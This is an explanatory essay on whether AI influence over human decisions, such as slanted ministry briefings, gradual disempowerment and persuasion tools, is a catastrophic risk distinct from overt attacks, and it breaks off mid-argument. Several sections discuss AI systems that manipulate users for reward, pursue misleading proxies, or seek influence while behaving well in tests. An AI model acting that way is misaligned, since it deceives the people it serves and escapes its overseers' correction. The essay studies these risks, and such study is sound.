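# Whether AI influence over human decisions is a catastrophic risk distinct from overt attacks

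## What it means to cause a catastrophe through influence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can contribute to severe harm through overt attacks or through influence over human decisions. In an overt attack, someone does harm directly with weapons, pathogens, force or hostile computer code. AI systems can influence decisions because they now write, select and summarise material that people read before they vote, legislate or give orders. Researchers disagree about whether influence alone could lead to a catastrophe, and about whether risk analysis should treat it separately or as part of the risks it contributes to.

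### Two ways to remove a safety rule

Suppose a country requires outside inspectors to check every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, and someone wants the government to drop the rule.

That person could use a stolen password to break into the ministry's network, delete the inspection schedule and lock the inspectors out of their files. Inspections would stop, but the attack would leave traces that security staff look for, such as a login at an odd hour, missing records and inspectors who cannot work. The minister would have made no choice, and once she learned what had happened, she could order her staff to restore the files and resume inspections.

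The person could instead leave the network alone and act through the AI assistant that the ministry's analysts use to prepare briefings, because the person controls the company that supplies it. The assistant starts to put the cost of inspections on the first page and the record of near-accidents in an annex. It lists studies that found inspections useless ahead of studies that found them useful. Every sentence is true. The analysts check the draft, a senior official approves it, and the minister thinks it over and signs an order that ends inspections. Officials carry out every visible step, and the files show a normal, lawful procedure. Restoring a backup can't reverse the order. Anyone who wants inspections back has to convince the minister that she judged wrongly, despite the many reasons in her briefing for the decision she made.

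Real campaigns usually combine cyberattacks with influence. An intruder might use hostile code to break into the network and rewrite the briefings, but the rule would still fall because the minister changed her mind. Libicki (2017) argued in *The Convergence of Information Warfare* that such combinations are normal, since almost any situation in which a cyberattack is useful also gives the attacker good reason to use other kinds of information warfare.

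*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of the briefing route. When people use an assistant to take over part of a decision, they hand some authority to whoever really controls it, and a malicious controller can nudge their decisions in a bad direction. Gabriel and colleagues write that this misuse "does not break the tripwire of what one might call an 'attack'". It might be legal and within the terms of service, and it may be hard to recognise. If a few assistants come to advise large numbers of people, one controller could reach all of them.

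Their definition of an attack is broader than the one used here and includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. So even someone using a broad definition would miss the case they have in mind. They argue for that case without a documented example, however, and leave cataloguing such misuse to others.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the information environment

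The minister's briefings are part of her information environment, meaning the sources, channels and filters through which people and institutions learn about the world. The Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project* describes it more loosely, as the space where people use tools from alphabets to AI to process information and make sense of the world. The assistant is a source when it drafts and a filter when it picks which studies to cite. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls an AI system that people have come to depend on in this way a "critical intermediary".

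Collective decision-making is how groups such as electorates, governments and agencies reach binding choices. A minister may sign an order alone, but the order binds every laboratory in the country and depends on what analysts drafted and officials approved. Anyone who influences one of these people can affect the result, so a small amount of influence in the right office might matter more than a large amount spread over the public.

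Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour by communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Both differ from coercion, where the target has no acceptable alternative and usually knows it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, and distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to subvert the target's reasoning. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the target's interests.

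Researchers disagree about where manipulation begins. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides, and the target could not easily find out. By that definition, the slanted briefing is probably manipulation, even though its sentences are true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as a matter of degree, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) accepts the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion in theory but finds it hard to maintain in practice, since many conversations contain both.

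Honest influence can go wrong too, so whether influence counts as catastrophic should not depend on whether it is honest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that in a period of very fast change, decision-makers may be unable to judge between conflicting pieces of AI advice, even when much of it is accurate. It also suggests that the biggest danger may be that people who have learnt to distrust AI persuasion will dismiss important new ideas that are correct.

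### Misuse, steering and drift

The assistant's briefings could lean against inspections for quite different reasons.

In the scenario so far, a person has biased the AI systems. This is misuse, and it resembles the older practice of information warfare, which The Cipher Brief describes as the deliberate use of information to confuse, mislead and affect an adversary's choices. Because the AI system does what its controller wants, stopping the harm means stopping the controller or taking the system away from them.

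Now suppose nobody asked for the slant. The developers trained the assistant by rewarding it whenever ministers adopted its proposals, and it now plans its briefings to get proposals adopted, leaving out whatever might make a minister hesitate. Such a system is misaligned, because it pursues an end that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Gabriel and colleagues note that a poorly aligned system could have an incentive to manipulate its user if manipulation brings it more reward. We can speak of a system's ends without assuming that it thinks as a person does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* draws on a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition distinguishes systematic steering from a slant that arises by chance.

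The remaining possibility is a shift that no person or AI system intends. For example, analysts in many ministries might use similar assistants that all give more weight to easily counted costs than to rare accidents, and over some years one safety rule after another could disappear. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes this worry as epistemic "monocultures", in which a whole society gathers information, frames problems and weighs evidence in the same few ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds two mechanisms. AI systems produce more material than people can verify, and they displace human authorities because they are always available and sound expert. On its account, collective decision-making gets steadily worse "without any single decisive failure", and the end point may be gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human control over society.

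These three cases adapt a scheme from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because a technology can do damage even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. They call such risks structural. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent but contested reading, this helped to start the war and widen it. A different choice by one person might prevent harm from misuse or an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same whatever any one person does.

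The two schemes don't match exactly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's accidents include any unintended behaviour, so an assistant's factual errors would count as accidents. Here, those errors belong with the unintended shift, because the assistant isn't steering towards anything. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a borderline case, a fitness assistant that was trained to keep users engaged and so doesn't tell them about the risks of excessive exercise. Whether this is steering or an unintended shift depends on whether the system plans for engagement or has only picked up habits that produce it, and an observer may not be able to tell.

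The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, covers much the same range of dangers: malicious actors who manipulate people into harmful decisions, a wider erosion of public trust in information, and AI systems that use manipulation to escape human oversight. It focuses on misuse but describes much of the evidence on misuse as relevant to the other dangers.

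### What counts as a catastrophe

People who disagree about whether influence is a catastrophic risk are sometimes using the word "catastrophic" differently. At least three meanings are in play.

The most concrete meaning of "catastrophe" is deaths or damage above some threshold, which laws and company policies set at different levels. A second meaning is the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, often called existential catastrophe. This includes extinction, but also a world in which people survive with no hope of a good future. A third meaning is the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself.

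Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* answers both no and yes to whether AI is an existential threat, because it uses "existential" in two senses. It first compares AI with COVID-19, which killed almost 7 million people, and with the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed more than 200,000, and concludes that AI is nowhere near able to do such damage, though its account of what AI systems cannot do is out of date. It then calls AI an existential danger in a "philosophical" sense, because people who hand their everyday judgements to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to make them.

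The cybersecurity expert Herbert Lin (2019), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls information warfare an existential threat "in its own right" because it could bring about a global information dystopia in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic government. Information warfare could be an existential threat in this sense without killing anyone, but the damage would have to last, since a country that recovers after a bad decade has not lost the ability to govern itself.

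Variations on the ministry example give different answers under the three meanings:

| What happens | Deaths or damage above a threshold | Permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Lasting loss of self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country drops the rule, a laboratory accident kills millions, and an inquiry brings the rule back | Yes | No | No |
| For decades, AI assistants steer one country's ministries and voters, nobody can check them, and no deaths follow | No | No | Yes |
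| The same happens in every country, and no society finds a way back | Not necessarily | Yes, if the future that results is far worse than it could have been | Yes |

The self-government meaning is the easiest for influence to satisfy, because it counts damage to decision-making as the harm itself. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power over people, including power gained through persuasion and automated advice, does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The table's middle row meets this requirement only by assuming that "nobody can check them", although elections, courts, rival parties and a free press all exist partly to provide such checks.

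### Four tests of distinctness

There is a cheap way to make influence a separate risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, such as whether one agent acts or many, and chooses its examples so that each differs from the others on at least one. Influence would clear that bar easily, but so would almost anything. A more demanding standard asks whether someone who has prepared well for attacks would still be exposed:

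1. Can influence lead to catastrophe with no attack?
2. Does it work through choices that people make themselves?
3. Are its warning signs different?
4. Do defences against attacks fail to stop it?

Only the no-attack test is relevant to whether influence is catastrophic by itself. Influence that fails this test could still need separate treatment if its signs and remedies differ enough from those of overt attacks.

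The no-attack test applies to a pathway, meaning a specified chain of events from an AI system's behaviour to severe harm. The laboratory accident passes. If terrorists instead exploit the missing inspections to steal and release a pathogen, the deaths come from an attack, and the slanted briefing was a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe from another cause more likely or worse. War is harder to classify. If bad advice leads a government to start a war, the pathway contains an attack on a strict reading, because weapons do the killing, but whoever shaped the advice attacked nobody. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar chain, in which AI makes governments fear for the safety of their nuclear forces and pushes them to escalate first, though the fighting might involve no AI systems. A looser reading counts only attacks by the source of the influence. This reading seems better for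 judging defences, since better protection against that source's attacks would not have helped. But it also counts as a risk from influence something that risk analysis already treats as a risk of war.

The own-choice test also needs care, because many attacks pass through a choice. An official who clicks on a link in a fraudulent email has chosen to click, but the code behind the link does the damage. In the briefing case, the harmful act is the minister's own order, which she has the authority to give and means to give. Susser and colleagues describe the difference as one between coercion, which constrains people, and manipulation, which directs them towards ends they may wish to avoid. They conclude that manipulation threatens personal autonomy. A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, rejects that inference, arguing that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous,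 and that any loss of autonomy has to be shown by experiment. The test works whoever is right, because it depends only on who made the choice and not on how free the choice was.

Warning signs of hidden influence are hard to find because the target learns of it late or never. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed an AI system trying to change their minds, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says that covertness is hard to establish, and that many systems may already be covert simply because people do not understand how they work. Watching the AI system instead may not help much, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. They also raise the possibility that harms too small to notice in one person add up to a large harm across a society. If so, the useful signs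 would be statistical patterns, such as many ministries shifting policy in the same direction at once, rather than the kind of alert that a computer intrusion triggers.

Defences against attacks protect only partly against harmful influence. A malware scanner would find nothing wrong with a slanted briefing, and the assistant has permission to be on the network. Military defences may fit no better. In testimony to Congress reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021), Lin suggested that the Pentagon was poorly positioned to protect the American public from information warfare, and said that adversaries had turned the country's constitutional protections into weapons. Some defences do apply to both problems. Network security stops an intruder who wants to rewrite the briefings, and Libicki concluded from the mixing of methods that the United States should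 increasingly treat the elements of information warfare as parts of one whole. Gabriel and colleagues also recommend much the same measures against many kinds of misuse, including adversarial testing before release and monitoring of outcomes across the population afterwards. Population monitoring has the best chance of catching the slanted briefing, but it would work only if it counted rules withdrawn as well as networks breached.

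## Arguments that influence alone could be enough

Several writers have described catastrophes that could happen without an attack. In their scenarios, people misuse AI, misaligned systems steer human decisions, or changes occur that nobody intends. No society has gone through any of these, so the arguments depend on how plausible their steps are, including the failure of the usual means of correction.

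### Small harms that add up

Early writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly described one decisive event. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any person, to make as many paperclips as it can. The system kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it can use. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the single-event view the decisive hypothesis and defends an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually have a large combined effect.

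Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems cause many disruptions in politics, the economy and security, none of them catastrophic alone.
2. These disruptions make one another worse.
3. New disruptions arrive faster than societies recover from old ones, so societies become more fragile.
4. A fragile enough society can collapse for good after a shock that a healthy one would survive.

Conclusion: AI could bring about an existential catastrophe even if no single AI system could cause one.

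Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, AI assistants take part in most daily decisions. Deepfakes (fabricated but convincing images, sound or video) and propaganda tailored to each reader have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation makes the next one easier. People can't tell whether documents, or even messages from friends, are genuine. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many stop voicing dissent. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the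 world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of fabricated stories have deepened social divisions, which now make it harder to restore order. AI errors that were minor in normal times spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments struggling with emergencies at home can't organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

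As written, the scenario fails the no-attack test, because a cyberattack starts the collapse and wars deepen it. A solar storm or a banking crisis could replace the cyberattack, since the hypothesis requires only some triggering event, but influence would still be one contributor among several. Distrust matters because it blocks recovery, and nothing in the scenario suggests that distrust would be enough if the economy and the power supply were otherwise sound.

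The argument's most questionable assumption is that damage outpaces recovery. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic does show that disruption can spread quickly, but the same connections also carried vaccine research and medical supplies, and most societies recovered. She acknowledges that researchers don't know how different feedback loops interact, or which signals would show that a society was close to a threshold, and she proposes computer simulations to study this. Her claim that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one could be true even if both are unlikely.

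### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs no triggering event. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that institutions can't run without people's work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook, they say, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

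1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they can't run without people.
2. AI systems will replace people in most roles, because organisations that keep people will lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions that can run without people will gradually stop serving them.
4. As one institution stops serving people, it pushes the others the same way, so they can't correct each other.

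Conclusion: humanity could permanently lose control of its future through ordinary decisions, with no attack and no AI system seeking power.

The economy depends on people both to work and to spend the wages they earn. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose that income unless governments redistribute wealth on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but direct an ever smaller share of what the economy does. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment leads fairly directly to mass deaths, but even relative disempowerment would deprive humanity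 of much of its potential if it were permanent.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with their community. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to cultural material could keep such an idea in circulation whatever happened to its believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, in which the harm was small. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

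States depend on people for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. They also cite "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits and ran its police and courts with AI systems would have even less reason to answer to its citizens. It might still hold elections, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

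Much of this argument, however, is about economic displacement rather than influence over beliefs. Workers lose bargaining power when machines can do their jobs, whatever they believe. So the argument gives a route to catastrophe without an attack, but one that combines changed decisions with displacement. Someone who doubts that AI will replace most human work can reject the conclusion and still worry about slanted advice.

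Kulveit and colleagues explain why using one of the institutions to keep another in check could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the state instead restricts harmful AI-made content, it gains power over what citizens see and hear. And giving voters more direct power over the state makes the state more vulnerable to whatever has distorted the culture.

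The premise that institutions stop serving people they don't need has apparent counterexamples. Retired people contribute little labour, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway built its democratic institutions before it found oil, and has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from it. These cases suggest that deliberate control, such as voting, can protect people who have little economic leverage. But in both cases the officials who count the votes and the police who enforce the results are still human, and Norway still needs its citizens' work. Nobody has observed a state where people still vote but the state depends on them for almost nothing else, so we can't tell from history whether voting would be enough.

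### Would people notice and correct course?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to regain control by voting, protesting or legislating, even if they notice they are losing it. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from the shift to AI can also spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Any restriction means giving up something valuable, and the incentive to evade it grows with the value given up.

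This describes a collective action problem, and societies sometimes solve those. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though each country had some reason to let the others pay. Substitutes were fairly cheap, whereas a country that gave up AI in its economy and armed forces might lose a great deal. So the objection is strongest while institutions still rely on people and countries would lose little by restricting AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the share of popular content created by people, and the complexity of new laws.

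Such measures help only while they remain reliable, and Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explains how they might stop being so. He contrasts persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. One can persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error can't be used to help him decide, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning, which finds whatever behaviour scores best on some measure, therefore makes the persuading much easier and the helping only a little easier. Christiano lists other pairs with the same structure, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

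1. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods and badly for goals that aren't.
2. AI will make trial and error far more powerful, while human reasoning improves little.
3. Organisations will hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins, or proxies, for what people want.
4. Under enough pressure, proxies come apart from the real goals, often because misleading people improves the score.
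5. People will lose the ability to repair the proxies, because judging a repair becomes too complex for them without help from similar AI systems.

Conclusion: measurable proxies, and not human intentions, will determine where society goes.

Christiano describes police forces that come to create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Lawmakers pass laws that seem to solve problems, and eventually keep up that appearance by undermining people's ability to see the problems. He answers the claim that people would notice mainly by predicting that they will sense vaguely that something has gone wrong, but without a clear moment when everyone agrees. They may also be getting richer, since appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the systems pursue.

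Christiano's argument depends largely on whether people lose the ability to repair proxies. He accepts that they will manage it for a while, and they could do so for much longer wherever they have a second measure that the AI system can't influence. If a police force suppresses complaints, hospitals still treat the injured and researchers can still survey victims. Such checks work less well when harm is rare or delayed. A ministry that judges its laboratory policy by money saved might look successful for twenty years, because a severe accident is unlikely in any given year, and the mistake might become clear only after an accident had killed millions. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for rare disasters and long-term policy than for daily services, where bad results show up quickly.

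### AI systems that speak for people, and systems that serve themselves

One remedy is to give everyone an AI delegate that understands their interests and argues for them as quickly and skilfully as opposing AI systems. If a loyal system negotiates your pay, reads new legislation and tells you how to vote, perhaps it doesn't matter that you can no longer keep up yourself.

Kulveit and colleagues list delegates among the measures worth developing, but they deny that it would be enough for individual AI systems to do what their designers intend. A delegate can only bargain with what its user has. If your labour is worth nothing and the state doesn't need your taxes, your delegate has little to offer, however well it negotiates. People and companies with more money might also buy better delegates. The competitive pressures described above would continue even if every system did what its user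 asked.

Delegates could do more if people had them early. While citizens still have votes, savings and useful skills, their delegates could warn them about the pattern and help millions of them agree on a response. That would address the coordination problem directly, as long as users could tell whether their delegates were loyal. But Christiano describes investors who try to use their profits to change the world, and whose advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. A delegate trained on user satisfaction could fail in the same way.

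A delegate might also be disloyal in a stronger sense. In the second half of his post, Christiano turns from bad proxies to misaligned systems that seek influence for ends of their own. His argument can be reduced to four premises:

1. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well.
2. A system that seeks influence would score well, because good scores win it wider use.
3. Tests can't reliably expose such a system, because it would also behave well in tests.
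4. Institutions come to rely on such systems so heavily that they can't run without them.

Conclusion: influence-seeking systems could take control from people, possibly by lawful means.

Early on, these systems would gain influence by being useful, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Christiano thinks the end would probably be violent and obvious, with many automated systems failing together during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. But he also describes "bloodless revolutions" in which the systems operate legally or through manipulation. In another version, military leaders give an order and find that the automated institution under them no longer obeys.

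The main uncertainty is whether training would produce influence-seeking systems at all, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, which makes the outcome more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right behaviour before it was capable enough to benefit from pretending to behave well. Christiano still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. He wrote in 2019, so his argument rests on general features of training and not on tests of current models.

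### Persuasion as a route to money and force

People could also use AI persuasion deliberately. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists tools that might make this easier, several of which already existed in weak form when it was written. "Analysers" work out which messages move which audience. "Feeders" choose what people read. Chatbots talk to people directly, and "coaches" tell a human persuader what to say next. Two other tools on the list are more speculative: drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that reliably make another AI system agree to something. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) focuses on AI companions and assistants, because they could spend far more time with each person than any campaign worker does.

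Put together, their case for deliberate influence looks like this:

1. AI will give some people or groups a lasting advantage in winning trust.
2. They can use it on people who already command money, officials or soldiers, or on the public that puts those people in charge.
3. The people they persuade will use their money and authority as the persuaders want.
4. The persuaders can spend what they gain on better tools and more data, so their advantage grows.

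Conclusion: a group could take lasting control of a state or an economy without attacking anyone.

Even if power ultimately rests on force, a chatbot does not need its own soldiers, because anyone who persuades the right people can direct an army without having to defeat one. Soldiers and police rarely choose their own targets. They follow orders from people who hold office, and those people hold office because voters, party members or colleagues put them there.

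Barnes describes how an assistant might win enough trust for this. It first gives people accurate and useful answers to everyday questions, which they can check. They then rely on it for questions they can't check, and eventually let it summarise the news and decide what reaches them. The same could happen in a defence ministry. Officials adopt an assistant because it handles routine work well, and soon it also drafts threat assessments and compares candidates for promotion. Whoever controls the assistant can make some threats look urgent and some officers look unreliable. Over several years, the controller's preferred candidates rise to positions where they sign the budgets and give the orders.

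Kokotajlo describes a slower route that works through the public. Groups with strong beliefs use persuasion tools to keep their own members loyal and to recruit outsiders. Large groups can pay for better tools and have more data to improve them, so many competing ideologies might quickly give way to fewer, more powerful ones. Their members vote, donate and take jobs in government. In Barnes's version, members also shield themselves and their children from outside material because they fear being manipulated by a rival's AI system.

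Most states divide authority so that no single adviser can direct the army. Suppose a plan needs five officials to agree, and a persuader has a 50% chance of convincing each one independently. The chance of convincing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but it rises to about 59% if the chance for each official is 90%. Divided authority therefore protects well against moderately good persuasion but much less against excellent persuasion. It also protects less if all five officials use the same assistant, because their judgements are then no longer independent.

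Persuaders who win control also have to keep it. If people later change their minds and protest, the new rulers must persuade them again, give way or use force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always had to worry that their own police and soldiers might refuse to act against the public, and that AI-run security forces would remove this worry. But using such forces against protesters would be an overt attack. So influence might be enough to take control, but keeping it against opposition could still require violence or a believable threat of it.

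### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

The deliberate case depends on persuasion working well enough, and Barnes gives good reasons to doubt that it does. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few simple ways for a stranger to control us. The CIA's MKUltra programme sought extreme methods of mind control and had little success. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Experiments can now measure how much AI systems persuade people in a conversation, but a limit found in short conversations might not apply to an assistant that someone consults every day for years.

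Barnes thinks the evolutionary argument applies mainly to short contact with people we don't trust. Friends and partners probably influence us far more, and until recently nobody could create such relationships on a large scale. An AI system would also only need to change someone's mind temporarily, as long as it brought the person back for more advice before the effect wore off. Training data would be cheap. She calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations after which people report their opinions.

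Even so, her estimates were modest. She gave a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would become technically possible well before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She counted a system as "highly persuasive" if about half of people would come to trust it over other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. She gave 30% each for influential companions and influential assistants. She called all these numbers "very made-up". The timing matters because an AI system that can plan and act over months could gain power in many ways, of which persuasion would be just one.

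Another reply to the ceiling objection is that small advantages may be enough, even if no single message is remarkable. Kokotajlo thinks it would matter a great deal if a tool helped a group's ideas spread 10% better. For example, if 1% of a population holds an idea, and the ratio of believers to everyone else grows by 10% in each round of spreading, then about 10% hold it after 25 rounds and 54% after 50.

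In the same calculation, if rival groups start using equally good tools after ten rounds, the ratio stops growing while less than 3% of the population holds the idea. Kokotajlo accepts that equal access might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but he expects access to be unequal. The argument therefore relies on the premise that AI gives someone a *lasting* advantage. Whether it does depends less on how persuadable people are than on whether a few companies or governments keep the best systems to themselves.

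A ceiling on mass persuasion might also matter less if only a few people need persuading. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. It argues that they would also be easier to persuade than most people, because their careers select for optimism about AI and because people favour things they helped to create. This claim about their psychology is a guess. Leaders also have staff, rivals and boards who might notice a sudden change of mind, though these people may be using the same AI systems.

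Kokotajlo and Barnes also disagree about recent history. Kokotajlo thinks people have become collectively worse at working out what is true since the internet and recommendation algorithms spread, and he takes this as a sign of what stronger tools would do. He therefore doubts that the truth will prevail just because every side has good software for making its case. Barnes thinks people probably exaggerate the effects of social media and that most past alarms about declining public reasoning were wrong.

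Kokotajlo and Barnes both think catastrophe through persuasion is unlikely. Kokotajlo expects gradual progress, improving defences and a moderate overall decline in collective judgement. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend. Barnes judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from standard alignment failures. She added that the two overlap, and that about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion.

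### What would make the change irreversible

The arguments that claim an existential catastrophe need the change to be permanent, and they give different reasons for expecting this.

| Argument | Is the change permanent? | What would prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Yes, by the definition of the accumulative hypothesis | Many institutions fail together, and nobody can organise a joint response |
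| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, in effect | People have nothing left to bargain with, and every country faces the same pressures |
| Christiano | Yes | AI systems outperform or oppose human attempts at correction |
| Barnes | Possibly, in extreme cases | Ideologies pass on unchanged, and their followers avoid outside information |
| Kokotajlo | Not necessarily | Society's poor judgement makes it miss its chance to prevent some other AI disaster |

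Barnes adds that even well-meaning developers could make their mistakes permanent. To train AI systems to tell the truth, they have to decide what counts as true, and any errors may then become fixed in the systems that everyone consults. She thinks the larger danger may come after people have solved alignment in the narrow sense that AI systems do as they are told. People might still not know how to reflect on their values with such persuasive systems around them.

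Taken on their own, changed beliefs are a poor basis for permanence, because people can change them again. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, even the worst political systems of the past relied on human beings, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Soldiers could refuse orders and workers could stop working. The best case for irreversibility therefore combines influence with automation:

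1. To reverse a harmful change, people have to know about it, agree on a remedy and have some means of making institutions comply.
2. AI control over the information environment could prevent them from knowing or agreeing.
3. AI replacement of workers, officials and soldiers could remove their means of making institutions comply.
4. If this happened in every country, no outside society could help.

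Conclusion: people might never be able to reverse the change.

The hardest claim to support is that this would happen in every country. Kulveit and colleagues and Christiano both expect countries that hold out to fall behind economically and militarily. But a poorer, weaker country can keep its own institutions for a long time if nobody conquers it. For the change to reach every country without an attack, each holdout would have to give in to trade pressure, debt, lobbying or persuasion. That could happen, since governments often copy richer neighbours. If stronger countries instead forced the last holdouts to comply, influence would have changed most countries, but an attack or the threat of one would have made the result permanent.

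## Whether influence is a risk in itself or makes other risks worse

In several of the scenarios above, influence does only part of the damage, and a cyberattack, a war or the automation of work does the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term "existential risk factor" for such contributions in *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, summarising his idea, defines this as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an "existential security factor" as one that decreases it.

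Taken literally, this definition would include an asteroid on course for Earth. The term is more useful for conditions that do harm through some other cause. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives an example from aviation. After a terrorist attack at one airport, planes had to divert to another, which became so crowded that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two of them collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history, which would not have happened without the attack.

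Something can be a catastrophic risk in itself and also make other risks worse. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe, and it would also leave the survivors less able to cope with a war. AI influence could be dangerous in both ways, so the useful question is how large each effect is.

Ord's definitions also affect the answer. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) reports that Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a world whose institutions had permanently stopped serving people might qualify. But Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and a slow decline in collective judgement may contain no such event. Anyone who follows that wording will classify slow influence as a risk factor, however much harm it does.

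### Where bad judgement weakens the defences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask why most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone. Their answer is that humanity has three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability *p* that a given hazard causes extinction is therefore

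*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, *g* is the chance that it then gets past the response, and *e* is the chance that it then gets past resilience as well.

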